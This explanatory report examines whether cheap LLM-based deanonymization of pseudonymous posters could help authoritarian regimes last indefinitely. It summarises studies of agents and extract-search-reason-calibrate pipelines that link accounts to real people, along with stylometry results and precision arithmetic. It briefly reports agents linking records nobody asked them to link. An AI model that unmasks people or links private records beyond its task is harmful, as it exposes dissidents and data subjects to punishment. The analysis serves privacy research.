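# Cheap unmasking of pseudonymous speech and the risk of permanent authoritarian rule

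## The question and the terms it needs

Pseudonymous speech is speech under a lasting name that does not reveal the speaker's legal identity. Much writing on internet forums is pseudonymous, and in countries that jail critics, pseudonyms have let some critics keep speaking. This protection was never complete, because a patient investigator can often identify a writer from details in the writing. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do much of this work. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated agent that takes a pseudonymous profile, searches the web and names a likely person, for one to four dollars a profile.

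A government could use the same method to unmask its opponents. If enough of them then stopped speaking out, opposition would become harder to organise, and authoritarian governments might last longer or, at the extreme, never fall. Each step in this argument needs its own evidence, and the argument fails if any step is wrong.

### Pseudonyms, anonymity and encryption

In this report, a *pseudonym* is a persistent name under which someone speaks without showing their legal identity. Persistence distinguishes it from plain anonymity. Unlike an unsigned leaflet, an account that has posted for two years has a record, which readers can use to judge whether to believe it or turn up where it asks them to. That record also gradually reveals who the writer is. *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols*, a 2013 guide from the IETF, the body that writes the internet's technical standards, explains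 that a pseudonym protects better when less personal data is linked to it and when its owner uses it less often and in fewer places. Those limits are hard to keep for a dissident who wants an audience.

In the same guide, a person is anonymous to a particular observer when that observer cannot distinguish them from the others in a group. The group shrinks as the observer learns more, so a writer may be anonymous to every reader but identifiable to the phone company.

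David Kaye, then the United Nations' expert on freedom of expression, explained in his 2015 *Report of the Special Rapporteur* that encryption hides a message's content from everyone but its recipient but leaves details such as the sender's network address exposed. A pseudonymous public post shows its content to everyone and hides only the author's identity, so encrypted messaging does not protect a person whose public posts are the evidence. Anonymising networks such as Tor hide the network address by relaying traffic through many computers, but the method of Lermen and colleagues works from the words themselves.

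*Unmasking*, which researchers usually call deanonymization, means linking a pseudonymous account to a real person. Whoever attempts it searches a *candidate pool*, the set of people or accounts that might contain the match, and either names someone or declines to guess. Pool size matters a great deal because a random guess is right half the time with two candidates but almost never with ten thousand.

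Recall and precision measure how well an attacker does. *Recall* is the share of identifiable accounts that the attacker links correctly. If 100 accounts have a true match in the pool and the attacker finds 54 of them, recall is 54%. *Precision* is the share of the attacker's named matches that are correct. If the attacker named 60 people to find those 54, precision is 90%, and six people have been wrongly linked to someone else's posts. An attacker can usually raise precision by naming matches only when the evidence is strong, but this lowers recall.

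### Practical obscurity

Most pseudonymous writers were protected mainly because finding them took more effort than it was worth to anyone. American lawyers call this kind of protection *practical obscurity*, a term that goes back to a dispute over criminal records. Journalists had asked the FBI for the "rap sheet" of a man with alleged links to organised crime. Each arrest on such a sheet was already public in some local court or police station. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Privacy Protection Under the Supreme Court's Reporters Committee Decision* (1989), the Supreme Court nevertheless let the FBI withhold the compiled file, reasoning that people have real privacy when facts about them are scattered and hard to assemble, and that a compilation takes it away.

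Justice Samuel Alito stated the idea most generally in his concurrence in *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 case in which police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for four weeks. Before computers, Alito wrote, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Tailing a car for a month would have taken a large team, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft, so police did it only in unusually important cases. Cheap GPS trackers removed that limit without any change in the law. In the same case, Justice Sonia Sotomayor added that cheap, secret monitoring evades the ordinary checks of limited police budgets and public hostility on police abuse.

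According to Hartzog and Stutzman (2013), online information is obscure if people cannot find it by searching, cannot get access to it, cannot tell whom it concerns or cannot make sense of it. A typical pseudonymous political post is obscure in only the third of these four ways. Anyone can find, open and understand it, as its author intended, but readers cannot tell who wrote it. Once somebody supplies the name, the post is no longer obscure.

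A 2013 essay from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society counts pseudonyms among the things that make a person obscure. It grants that a competent and determined searcher with the right tools will always succeed in identifying someone, but the effort deters everyone else. Lermen and colleagues define practical obscurity in almost the same way, as the assumption that unmasking is possible in theory but too expensive to carry out broadly. They conclude that this assumption no longer holds because the price has fallen, not because their system has superhuman detective skill. It uses clues that a skilled investigator would also recognise.

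### We Are All Khaled Said

On this account, practical obscurity should protect the many writers no one is looking for, but not the few the police badly want. The best-known case of pseudonymous dissent does not fit this prediction neatly.

In June 2010 two Egyptian police officers beat a 28-year-old man, Khaled Said, to death in Alexandria. Wael Ghonim, a Google marketing executive living in Dubai, set up a Facebook page called "We Are All Khaled Said". *Protest leadership in the age of social media* (Poell, Abdulla and colleagues, 2015) reports that Ghonim ran it with the journalist AbdelRahman Mansour under a pseudonym meaning "The Martyr", and that it drew 250,000 likes in its first three months. The page began with complaints about police brutality and moved on to silent street protests. On 14 January 2011, the day Tunisia's ruler fell, it called for mass protests on 25 January. Jadaliyya,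 an online magazine about the Middle East, credits the date to Mansour. Newsweek's *How Wael Ghonim Sparked Egypt's Uprising* reports that more than 50,000 people clicked "yes" within three days. President Hosni Mubarak stepped down in February.

Ghonim's followers did not know who he was, and some did not mind. "We do not care who the administrator is", a 23-year-old protester says in *We are all Khaled Saeed*, an Egypt Independent article from the summer of 2010. Ghonim, who reported death threats, would speak to the newspaper only over Google's chat service because he believed that Skype might expose his network address.

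Ahmed Saleh, another of the page's administrators, told Boston Review that they heard every day that police and state security were searching for whoever ran it. The administrators took precautions but dropped them when a connection was slow or they had to post from a public device. Saleh knew of ways the authorities could have located them, but the authorities never did. Officers seized Ghonim on 28 January, three days after the first protest. As far as Saleh knew, they wanted him for something else and learned of his link to the page only by interrogating him. This is one insider's account, and Saleh had no access to the security service's files. If it is right, Ghonim stayed hidden mostly because the investigators lacked skill.

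Facebook's own rules came closer to stopping the page. The company required real names, and it took the page down in late November 2010, around a parliamentary election. Global Voices' *Egypt* (2010) put the page's following above 300,000 by then. Saleh blamed a flood of complaints organised by state security. In emails quoted in The Daily Beast's *Middle East Uprising*, a Facebook official said the reason was a fake administrator account. The page returned once Nadine Wahab, an Egyptian activist in Washington, lent it her real account. A government can thus use the fact that a name is false against a speaker without learning who the speaker is.

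The page's own staff disagree about how much it mattered. Saleh thought Tunisia's example was the main trigger and the revolution would have started without Facebook, but that the page made it shorter, better organised and less bloody. Wahab pointed to the people who had organised on the ground.

### From a name to permanent rule

The feared path from unmasking to permanent dictatorship has six stages: identification, punishment, silence, failed organising, regime survival and lock-in.

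Identification means that the state unmasks a speaker, or that someone else does and passes the name to the state. In earlier police states, the names often came from *informants*, people who secretly report on others to a security service. Punishment can mean prison, a lost job, or a visit to the speaker's parents.

Everybody else responds with silence. A *chilling effect* occurs when people withhold lawful or harmless speech because they fear surveillance or punishment. *Preference falsification* goes further, in that people publicly profess a view they do not hold, as when someone who detests the president hangs the president's portrait in the shop window. The neighbours then see one more apparent supporter and underestimate how many others share their discontent.

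That misjudgement matters for organising because of how protests grow. In a *protest cascade*, each person who joins makes it safer for the next, since the police cannot arrest everyone and a large crowd is evidence that others feel the same. The 50,000 public "yes" replies to Ghonim's invitation may have worked this way. If fear keeps the first few hundred people away, the thousands who would have followed may never join, even though they are as angry as before.

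The *turnover hazard* is the probability that a regime ends in a given year, if it has lasted until then. If five of every hundred such regimes fall each year, the hazard is 5%. *Lock-in* is a political order so stable that it is likely to last for centuries or indefinitely. A regime can become much longer-lived without being close to lock-in. At a constant hazard of 5%, a regime lasts twenty years on average. Halving the hazard doubles the average to forty years, which may be the rest of their lives for the people living there, but the chance of the regime reaching three centuries is still only about one in two thousand. Lock-in requires a hazard that is close to zero and stays there.

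The full sequence can be no more likely than its least likely transition, because the probabilities multiply. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each of the five transitions between stages has an 80% chance of happening once the stage before it has happened. The full sequence then has about a 33% chance. If one transition has only a 5% chance, the total drops to about 2%, and it can't exceed 5% however likely the other four are.

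The arithmetic is too strict in one respect, because stages can be skipped. The IETF's engineers noted that the mere possibility of surveillance may change how people behave, and Sotomayor made the same point about citizens who know the government may be watching. One well-publicised arrest can quieten thousands of people whom nobody has identified. So a low rate of punishment among unmasked speakers would not by itself show that the chain stops at punishment.

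### What cheap unmasking would add

Authoritarian states already have police, prisons, censors and phone records, and many of their critics are already silent. The question is therefore about the *marginal effect* of cheap unmasking, which is the change it causes when the state's other powers stay the same.

Two hypothetical governments each face 100 critical accounts. The first has a real-name law, which requires platforms to register users under their legal identities, and can already identify 95 of the critics, so a language model can identify at most five more. The second government's critics write on a foreign platform that ignores its requests, and its investigators have identified only ten. The same model, at the same price, could identify up to 90 more. Even if it did, the marginal effect on how long the government survives could range from nil to large, depending on the later links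 between identifying critics and staying in power.

Some people expect that effect to be large, because pseudonymous speech is often the only free speech left. In Saleh's account of Egypt before 2011, emergency law made it illegal for five people to gather, and the unfiltered internet was where young Egyptians could talk politics, partly because it hid who they were. On this view, a state that can name every commenter for a few dollars closes the one space it had not bothered to police, and reaches people it never considered important enough to investigate.

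Moving abroad may not restore that protection. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a September 2026 report from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes how state-linked groups, contractors and spyware vendors used Claude to build and run surveillance, some of it aimed at dissidents in exile. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026) gives a summary. In *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026) call on AI companies to curb such use. All the cases they discuss come from Anthropic's own report, which covers surveillance in general, not only unmasking.

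Others expect cheap unmasking to add little to what states can already do. In 2015, well before language models could do this work, Kaye called the privacy that pseudonyms give "superficial and easily disturbed by Governments", even though he was defending anonymity. He listed wiretaps, location tracking, data-mining and officers on foot as tools states could use instead. A security service that wants to find a particular organiser has those tools, along with informants and the power to pressure platforms. Cheaper unmasking would give it a longer list of suspects but no more interrogators or cells, so a service already short of those would gain little.

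The disagreement is largely about what was holding such states back, and Ghonim's case is hard for either side to explain. Egypt's police had the older tools and a strong motive, but by Saleh's account they didn't learn that Ghonim was the man they were looking for until they had arrested him over something else. By then the crowds were in the streets. Protesters in Tahrir Square proclaimed the missing Ghonim their symbolic leader, and people created new Facebook pages titled "We Are All Wael Ghonim".

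## How language models link a pseudonym to a person

To identify a pseudonymous writer, an investigator works out from the posts what sort of person is writing, then looks for a real person who fits. A home town, a profession and an unusual hobby may together fit only one person in a country.

Lermen and colleagues tested how well language models do both steps. In some experiments they used the web-searching agent, a model that decides what to look up next. In others they built a fixed pipeline that compares one large collection of profiles with another. Using the agent is closer to what a police officer with a chatbot subscription could do. The pipeline let them measure how success changes with the number of candidates and how much people have written.

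### An agent with a search engine

A test like this requires accounts whose owners the researchers already know. Lermen and colleagues found 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose public profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model condensed each user's comments into a description of their career, age, interests and so on, including details the user had only implied. The researchers then had a model delete details that directly identified the owner, such as personal web addresses, social media handles and the names of the user's own software projects. It kept universities, hobbies and the names of colleagues. The agent received the cleaned description and either named someone or gave up.

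It named 226 of the 338 people correctly and 25 wrongly. Three smaller tests went less well:

| People tested | Number | Named correctly | Named wrongly | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 67% | 90% |
| Academics on Reddit | 25 | 13 | 5 | 52% | 72% |
| Reddit users discussing careers | 36 | 9 | 1 | 25% | 90% |
| Scientists interviewed by Anthropic | 33 | 9 | 2 | 27% | 82% |

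The people in the careers group had posted their own LinkedIn pages to get comments on their CVs. Recall was low for this group, probably because many of them discussed software jobs only in general terms, without mentioning an employer or project.

The scientists are the only people in the table who were really anonymous. Anthropic had published transcripts of interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, with identifying details removed, and Lermen and colleagues ran the agent on 33 who talked about their past research. The scientists' identities are not public, so the researchers checked the agent's eleven names by hand. They rejected two because the transcript contradicted the person's academic record, and counted the other nine as correct based on their best judgement.

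In the abstract of a conference version, Lermen and colleagues put the time at minutes per target, compared with hours for a human investigator. A single search costs one to four dollars, but some searches fail, so each correct name costs more. At 67% recall, a correct name takes about one and a half searches, or $1.50 to $6. At 25% recall, it takes four searches, or $4 to $16. These figures exclude the wages of whoever checks the names, and they assume that the agent could in principle find the person behind every account. If it could do so for only one account in ten, each correct name would cost about ten times as much, or $15 to $160.

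### Four stages: extract, search, reason, calibrate

The agent tests are small, give a single recall figure instead of showing how recall changes as the attacker becomes more cautious, and can't separate the model's contribution from the search engine's. The pipeline avoids these problems. Its main test ran in the opposite direction, from a known name to a hidden account, as an employer or a police force with a list of suspects might. Lermen and colleagues took 987 LinkedIn profiles and tried to find each person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users.

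In the *extract* stage, a model turns everything a user has posted into a short biography. A model does the same for the LinkedIn page, which yields mostly jobs and schools. This puts the user's years of arguments about software and the LinkedIn CV into a comparable form.

In the *search* stage, the computer turns each biography into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then picks the 100 Hacker News biographies, out of 89,000, whose embeddings are closest to that of the LinkedIn biography, so no model has to read every pair.

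In the *reason* stage, a cheap model reads those 100 candidates and picks the most likely one, or none. A stronger model then compares that candidate with the LinkedIn profile in detail and decides whether they are the same person.

In the *calibrate* stage, the stronger model gives each proposed match a confidence score, and the attacker names someone only if the score is above some threshold.

For comparison, the researchers adapted a method that Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov published in 2008 for matching anonymous film ratings, which Netflix had released for a programming contest, to reviews on the public film site IMDb. The adapted version describes each person using a fixed list of 332 attributes, such as programming languages, cities, employers and schools. An attribute shared by *c* users has a weight of 1/log(1 + *c*), so rare attributes count for more. With natural logarithms,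 a skill that 10 users have weighs about 0.42 and one that 10,000 users have weighs about 0.11. The similarity of two profiles is the total weight of the attributes they share, divided by the total weight of the attributes that either has.

With the threshold set so that 99% of the names were right, the older method identified 0.1% of the accounts and the full pipeline identified 45.1%. Search alone identified 4.4%, so nearly all of the gain at that precision came from having a model read and reason about the shortlist. The 45.1% figure is somewhat uncertain, because a separate run that varied the number of candidates identified only 33.0% at the same precision with all 89,000 candidates. The results at 90% precision were more consistent, at 54.2% and 55.2%.

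Lermen and colleagues also tried a different way to calibrate. They split each Reddit user's comments into an earlier and a later half, with a year's gap between them, and tested how well the halves could be matched. A model compared proposed matches two at a time and judged which was more plausible. After fifteen rounds, the researchers ranked all the matches much as a chess federation ranks players. This raised recall from 20.3% to 38.4% at 99% precision. The method needs a large batch of accounts to compare with one another, so it is useless to a stalker with one target but suits an organisation processing thousands.

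### More candidates and fewer clues

A state looking for a critic may have millions of people to choose from, so it matters how fast recall falls as the pool grows. In the LinkedIn test it fell slowly. At 90% precision the pipeline found 68.3% of accounts among 1,000 candidates, 63.2% among 10,000 and 55.2% among 89,000. Each tenfold increase cost about nine percentage points, and the researchers fitted a straight line to the results:

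recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(number of candidates)

Extending the line gives about 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million, which is more than the population of most countries. The 27% figure is for a pool a thousand times larger than any tested, and the line may not stay straight that far out. The extrapolation also assumes that every candidate has left some text to compare. A national population register with 100 million names and birth dates would give this pipeline very little to match against.

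The amount a person revealed made a bigger difference than the size of the pool. To measure this, Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users who had posted both in the main film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones, and treated the two sets of posts as separate accounts. They reduced each account to only a list of films with opinions and dates. If someone praises the same actor in the same rooftop scene in both places, to adapt an example the researchers invented, the model can use that as evidence that the accounts match.

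At 90% precision, the pipeline linked 3.1% of the users who had discussed only one film in both places. That rose to 8.4% for two to four shared films, 23.2% for five to nine, and 48.1% for ten or more. Overall recall was 8.5% because nearly half of the users had only one shared film and only 241 had ten or more. Film opinions are weaker evidence than a job history, but they still made fairly talkative people identifiable.

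Two films can be enough to identify a user when the records are more exact. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, reused the Netflix data, in which every rating has a number of stars and a date. They drew pools of 1,000 users and gave an agent a fragment of one user's history, after changing about half of the ratings by a star and shifting the dates by up to three weeks. From two films, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right user 79.2% of the time. The older matching method did so 56.0% of the time, or 60.2% when the researchers allowed larger differences in date.

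That result depends on the model. An agent running Claude 4.5 found only 53.3% from two films, and its score varied widely between samples. With eight films, the older method already reached 98.3%, which left GPT-5 little room to improve. The reduction in human work may matter more. Someone had to design the older method and tune it to the data, whereas Ko and colleagues gave the agents only general, plain-language instructions to compare films, ratings and dates.

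They also found that agents sometimes link records when nobody has asked them to. In a separate test, they gave an agent two tables of ten people each, with exactly one person in both, and asked an innocent question, such as whether customers who write reviews also spend more. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 14 to 16 of 20 cases, depending on the type of clue, and GPT-5 did so in zero to five. Unprompted linking adds little to the powers of a government that wants names, because it will ask for them. It is more worrying for a charity or a newspaper that uses an agent to analyse its own confidential data.

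The same researchers also tested a messier source, search histories that the internet company AOL released without names in 2006. They excluded people who had searched for their own names, then chose 40 histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or niche interests. An agent with web access named the person in ten cases that the researchers could confirm from public evidence. Because they had picked histories that looked promising, this one-quarter success rate doesn't show what share of all AOL users an agent could identify.

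### People who had already named themselves

Every Hacker News user in the tests by Lermen and colleagues had publicly attached a real name to the account. People who do that have little reason to be careful about what else they reveal. Deleting the link afterwards leaves comments that still describe the conference they spoke at or the company they left. The researchers acknowledge that the edited profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. The 67% figure therefore probably overstates what the same agent would achieve against people who were trying to hide.

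The test on split Reddit accounts avoids this problem because nobody in it had to reveal a name. It achieved 67.3% recall at 90% precision with 10,000 candidates. But two halves of one account resemble each other more than a person's everyday account resembles a secret one. The test also included only heavy users, with at least 200 comments over at least three years.

The researchers deleted reused handles and links to personal sites, which a real investigator would look for first. The test therefore understates how easily an investigator could identify some people who believe they are anonymous but have left these clues.

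Lermen and colleagues argue that precision should carry over to ordinary accounts even if recall does not, because a well-calibrated attacker who lacks evidence will decline to guess. This is plausible, but they did not test it on people who were hiding their identities. They also used the correct answers to set the thresholds for 90% and 99% precision. Precision falls when few of the accounts searched have a match in the pool.

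The Anthropic interviews give a rough idea of how much the match rate depends on whose transcripts are chosen. Besides the 125 scientists, Anthropic interviewed 1,125 other people about their work, and two later projects tried to identify the speakers in all 1,250 transcripts. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) reports 53, or 4.2%, though some of those identify only a small group, such as a paper's co-authors. Among the scientists who had described their research, the figure was 27%. Most people mention fewer unique details in an interview than a scientist does, and have less about those details online. Still, 3.4% is closer to a minimum than to an estimate, because it leaves out correct guesses that nobody could confirm, and part of the attack used a small, cheap model.

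### What people say and how they say it

Nearly everything so far depends on content, such as jobs, places and films. Writing also carries habits of style, such as sentence length, punctuation and the frequency of words like "the" and "which". *Stylometry*, the measurement of these habits, is much older than language models. It worries people who need anonymity because a dissident can decide never to mention a home town, but probably doesn't know how often they use semicolons.

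*On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification* (Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues, 2012) reports the best-known large test, which compared anonymous writing with the work of up to 100,000 bloggers. Given three blog posts, the program's first choice was right 20% of the time, according to *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), an explanation published at the time. The true author was among its top 20 choices 35% of the time, according to the summary quoted in Slashdot's *Anonymous Cowards, Deanonymized*. When the program gave only answers with fairly high confidence, more than 80% of them were right, but it identified only about 10% of the authors. These results were striking in 2012, since a random guess among 100,000 bloggers would be right once in 100,000 tries. But the program needed a prepared collection of each candidate's writing, and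 it still missed most people.

At first, adding a language model to this kind of analysis helped little. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, measurements such as average word length and punctuation counts and asked it to identify who wrote English news articles. When it had to find candidates through web search, it never identified the true author, and its list of 20 candidates included that person 1.2% of the time. With a prepared database of journalists' work, the list included the true author 78.1% of the time, but its first choice was right for only 7.8% of articles and one of its top three for 15.6%.

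The model did far better when it started with a suspect. Zhang and Zhang gave the model up to 500 articles by one journalist and asked it to identify that journalist's articles in a mixed set, where they made up half the total. It scored 0.83 on a scale that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. With ten suspects, the score fell to 0.36. On this evidence, style is more useful for checking a name an investigator already has than for finding one.

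This conclusion may already be out of date for people who publish a lot. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper pasted 125 words of an unpublished column into Claude Opus 4.7, with web search and memory off, and it named Piper as the likeliest author. Piper reported in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that the model also identified Piper from a school progress report and a college application essay from fifteen years earlier. It failed to identify friends of Piper's who had published little under their own names, although it sometimes named other people in the same circle. Piper thought the model's stated reasons were often nonsense produced after the fact.

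*Claude doesn't know who you are*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the next version, Opus 4.8, refused much more often and never managed to name a minor writer whom Opus 4.7 had recognised. Some commenters suspected that Anthropic had trained the model not to answer, while others thought it had got worse at the task.

### What newer models can do

In November 2026, *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) supplemented such anecdotes with a large experiment. The researchers gave models a single text and no search engine, list of candidates or other samples, so the models had to rely on what they had learned in training. One test used 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2020. Nobody had ever published the reviews or the reviewers' names. Hal Daumé III, one of the researchers, could check the answers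 because he had helped to run the conference.

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released earlier that month, named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. Opus 5.5, less than two months older, did so for 49%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only open-weight model in the test (one that anyone can download and run), did so for 5%. Even Anthropic's two models, which refused most often, did so on fewer than 2% of documents.

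Reviewers at such a conference are unusually easy to identify, since most have published papers under their own names on the same subjects. The team's test on Reddit is closer to ordinary pseudonymous speech. Given one new comment, Fable 5.2 named the account behind it 31% of the time, compared with 17% for Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2's success rate was 69% for users with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the previous year and 2% for users with none. It named 79% of authors in a forum for C++ programmers and 13% in one about anthropology.

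These answers are usernames rather than real identities, so the result threatens the separation between accounts. If someone sets up a new account for one dangerous post, the post may lead back to an old account with ten years of personal detail in it, which an agent could then use to identify them. Desai and colleagues did not test these two steps together, but they expect the combination to make anonymity even harder to keep.

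The results also show that the method's success depends on how familiar the model is with the writer. The team had each model rate its familiarity with each name from 0 to 3, then compared the ratings with how often it identified the person. Fable 5.2 identified 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3 and none of those by people it rated 0. Extra computing time helped most with accounts in between. For Reddit accounts only slightly familiar to Fable 5.2, the highest setting raised accuracy from 8% to 38%. So as models improve, the group at risk expands from the most prolific writers to less prolific ones.

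It is unclear how much of this recognition comes from style. Among 1,559 published reviews from scientific journals, Fable 5.2 named 80% of the reviewers who had cited their own work and 17% of the rest. Desai and colleagues also had another model rewrite the texts to disguise the style but keep the meaning. Opus 5.5's accuracy on Reddit fell only from 17% to 10%, which suggests that it relied mostly on content. On a smaller set of private reviews, accuracy fell from about 41% to 15%, so style probably mattered more there.

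Wen and Li tested whether AI agents could identify people from facts alone, without their writing style. They collected facts about 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum, and had a language model write an imaginary interview with each in its own words. Agents then had up to ten web searches to identify each person, with pages from the original forum blocked. The best five of fifteen set-ups each identified between 47% and 48% of the people. In the six best set-ups, names that the agents marked as high-confidence were correct 89% to 97% of the time.

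Speed varied more than accuracy, with the five best agents averaging between 41 and 258 seconds per interview. Most failures happened at the search stage. Once a page with the right person's name appeared in the results, the agents recognised it 91% of the time, but even the best agent found such a page for only 53% of interviews. Three open-weight models named 15% to 28% of the people from memory alone. Everyone in the sample had described themselves in public, so it has the same bias as the Hacker News sample.

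Two of the five best set-ups ran open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, both from Chinese companies. A company that offers a model only through its own service can refuse requests or watch for customers looking up thousands of strangers. A developer has no such control over an open-weight model that a security ministry runs on its own computers. Desai and colleagues found that open-weight models were far behind closed ones at recognising an author from memory, but Wen and Li found no gap when an agent can search the web.

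### Languages other than English

Most people who live under authoritarian governments don't write in English, but the tests above used mostly or entirely English text. No published study appears to have identified by name the person behind a pseudonymous account in Arabic, Persian, Russian or Chinese.

There is some evidence that language models can link texts by writing style alone. In *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) used a language model's word probabilities to judge whether two texts share an author. They report strong results in several languages, and the method improved with larger models. *Leveraging Multilingual Training for Authorship Representation* (2025) describes a system trained on many languages, but all of its non-English text came from Wikipedia discussion pages,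 which are a poor stand-in for political argument on Telegram.

Current models read the major languages well, so extracting a biography from Persian posts is probably not much harder than from English ones. The named records available to match against that biography could differ more. Lermen and colleagues had LinkedIn, where people voluntarily publish their careers in a standard form. An agent limited to the open web would find less in places where few people keep such profiles. A government would need the open web less, because it holds tax, school and employment records that no researcher could use.

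Many exiles and professionals also write in two languages, perhaps criticising the government under a pseudonym in Arabic and publishing under their own names in English. *Leveraging Multilingual Training for Authorship Representation* does not settle whether style can link the two sets of writing. Habits of punctuation and word choice may not carry over from one language to the other, but biographical details would, such as references to the same hospital, graduation year and brother in Montreal.

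## Wrong matches, rare dissidents and attempts to hide

In most of the tests by Lermen and colleagues, every account had a true match somewhere in the candidate pool. Police working through critical posts can't count on that, because some critics live abroad and others have never published anything under their own names. Any name the police give for an account without a match is wrong, so precision depends on how common such accounts are.

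### When most accounts have no match

Lermen and colleagues express this dependence in a formula:

precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

π is the share of accounts that have a match in the pool, and R is recall. W is the share of matchable accounts for which the attacker names the wrong person, and F is the share of unmatchable accounts for which the attacker names anyone. The numerator represents the correct names and the denominator all the names. When π falls, R, W and F don't change, because each describes only one kind of account. But unmatchable accounts make up more of the total, so precision drops.

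Suppose a government collects 100,000 critical accounts and every one has a match. Assume recall is 27%, as extrapolated earlier for a pool of 100 million, and precision is 90%. The government gets 27,000 correct names and 3,000 wrong ones, and learns nothing about the other 70,000 accounts. In the formula, R is 27% and W is 3%.

Now let F also be 3%, which is an invented figure. The attacker then misnames 3% of accounts of either kind, so the number of wrong names stays at 3,000 while the number of correct ones shrinks:

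| Accounts with a match, out of 100,000 | Correct names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 27,000 | 3,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 2,700 | 3,000 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 270 | 3,000 | 8% |

The attacker can respond by requiring more confidence before naming anyone, which reduces all three rates. How far recall falls depends on how much people have revealed. Raising precision from 90% to 99% reduced recall by about a sixth in the LinkedIn test, but by two-thirds among the Reddit film fans, from 8.5% to 2.8%.

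Lermen and colleagues tested how rare matches could become before the method failed. Of the split Reddit accounts they used, 5,000 had their other half in a pool of 10,000 and 5,000 did not. They measured the three rates, then calculated precision for different values of π. Even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, the program would still find at least 9% of the matchable accounts at 90% precision. They left out the tournament ranking that gave their best results, because the formula doesn't work when accounts are ranked against one another.

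The 9% figure is based on little data. When matches are that rare, a program with 90% precision can give a false name to only about one unmatchable account in a million. The researchers had 5,000 such accounts, so even one false name would have been 200 times that rate, and the program must have made none. But a program that falsely named one unmatchable account in 1,700 would still have about a one in twenty chance of making no false matches in this test, and its precision would be below 2%. The test shows that rare matches don't necessarily defeat the method, but not that a government could trust the names.

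The government also cannot easily find out how many of its matches are wrong. In an online account of their work, Lermen and colleagues ask how anyone could verify that the AI had found the right person, since the true owners of real anonymous accounts are unknown. Police can check a match in ways that researchers cannot, such as seizing a phone or interrogating the suspect, but this takes officers' time. They could also test the method on citizens whose accounts they already know, although those people may be easier to identify than the ones in hiding.

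Otherwise they must rely on the model's own confidence. In the six best set-ups that Wen and Li tested, high-confidence names were usually right, but only 18% to 45% of all names were. The labels don't mean the same thing in every model, though. Names that Gemini 3.1 Pro rated "very high" were right 97% of the time, and those it rated "high" only 44%. The agents also tended to name somebody when they were wrong. When the right person had appeared in the search results but the agent settled on another answer, that answer was a specific wrong person 82% of the time.

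### A million people and ten threats

Some researchers think errors of this kind permanently limit what AI can do for dictators. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) describe what they call the autocrat's calibration dilemma. Any system that predicts who is a threat needs a cut-off score. Lowering it to catch more real opponents also sweeps in more innocent people, who become aggrieved, and raising it to spare them lets more real opponents through.

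Wrong matches are the biggest problem when opponents are rare. In one example, a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. It probably catches all ten, but it also flags 1% of everyone else, or about 10,000 people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat. Raising accuracy to 99.9% would still leave about 1,000 innocent people on the list. Officers would have to check every name to avoid punishing the wrong people, and they would then lose the speed that made the system attractive.

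Anastasopoulos and Lian give two more reasons why better models won't remove the dilemma. Citizens adapt to what the system monitors by using coded language, leaving phones at home or moving to private chats, so a model trained on last year's behaviour goes out of date. Officials also distort the data to suit their superiors, hiding trouble from those who want calm and inflating the number of threats for those who want vigilance.

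Anastasopoulos and Lian's main case is the health code that China used during the pandemic, which gave each person a green, yellow or red status. A red code could confine people to their homes, and some who got one by mistake had no workable way to appeal. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that such grievances contributed to the White Paper protests of November 2022, after which the government abruptly dropped most of the controls. They call this cycle of tightening and sudden loosening "threshold whiplash".

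The arithmetic is right, but it applies to predicting what people will do. Unmasking starts with a post that someone has already written and the government dislikes. The government doesn't have to search a million people for ten critics, because the critics have already posted under pseudonyms. Precision then depends on the share of those accounts that have a match, which could be most of them if the government has good records. In the example with 100,000 matchable accounts, nine in ten names are right, compared with one in a thousand in the scan.

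Anastasopoulos and Lian say that AI is much better at confirming the identity of a known suspect than at picking risky people out of a population. Unmasking falls between these tasks because the police have no suspect, but there is a single right answer that they can sometimes check. Checking 30,000 names at an hour each would take fifteen officers about a year. The police could instead check only the 500 names in which the model was most confident.

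The dilemma returns if the government wants to know which critics are dangerous, because a list of people who complained online doesn't show which of them could lead a strike. Still, unmasking narrows the search. A 99%-accurate prediction about 30,000 named people would flag about 300 innocent ones rather than 10,000. It would also miss anyone who never posted or whose account the attacker failed to link. At 27% recall, about seven of the ten real threats would be missing from the list even if all ten had posted.

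Adapting is also harder for people who have already spoken, because they can't change what they have already written. If they protect themselves by moving from public posts to private chats, the government loses some information but also removes them from public debate, which may have been its aim.

### What a regime loses by punishing the wrong person

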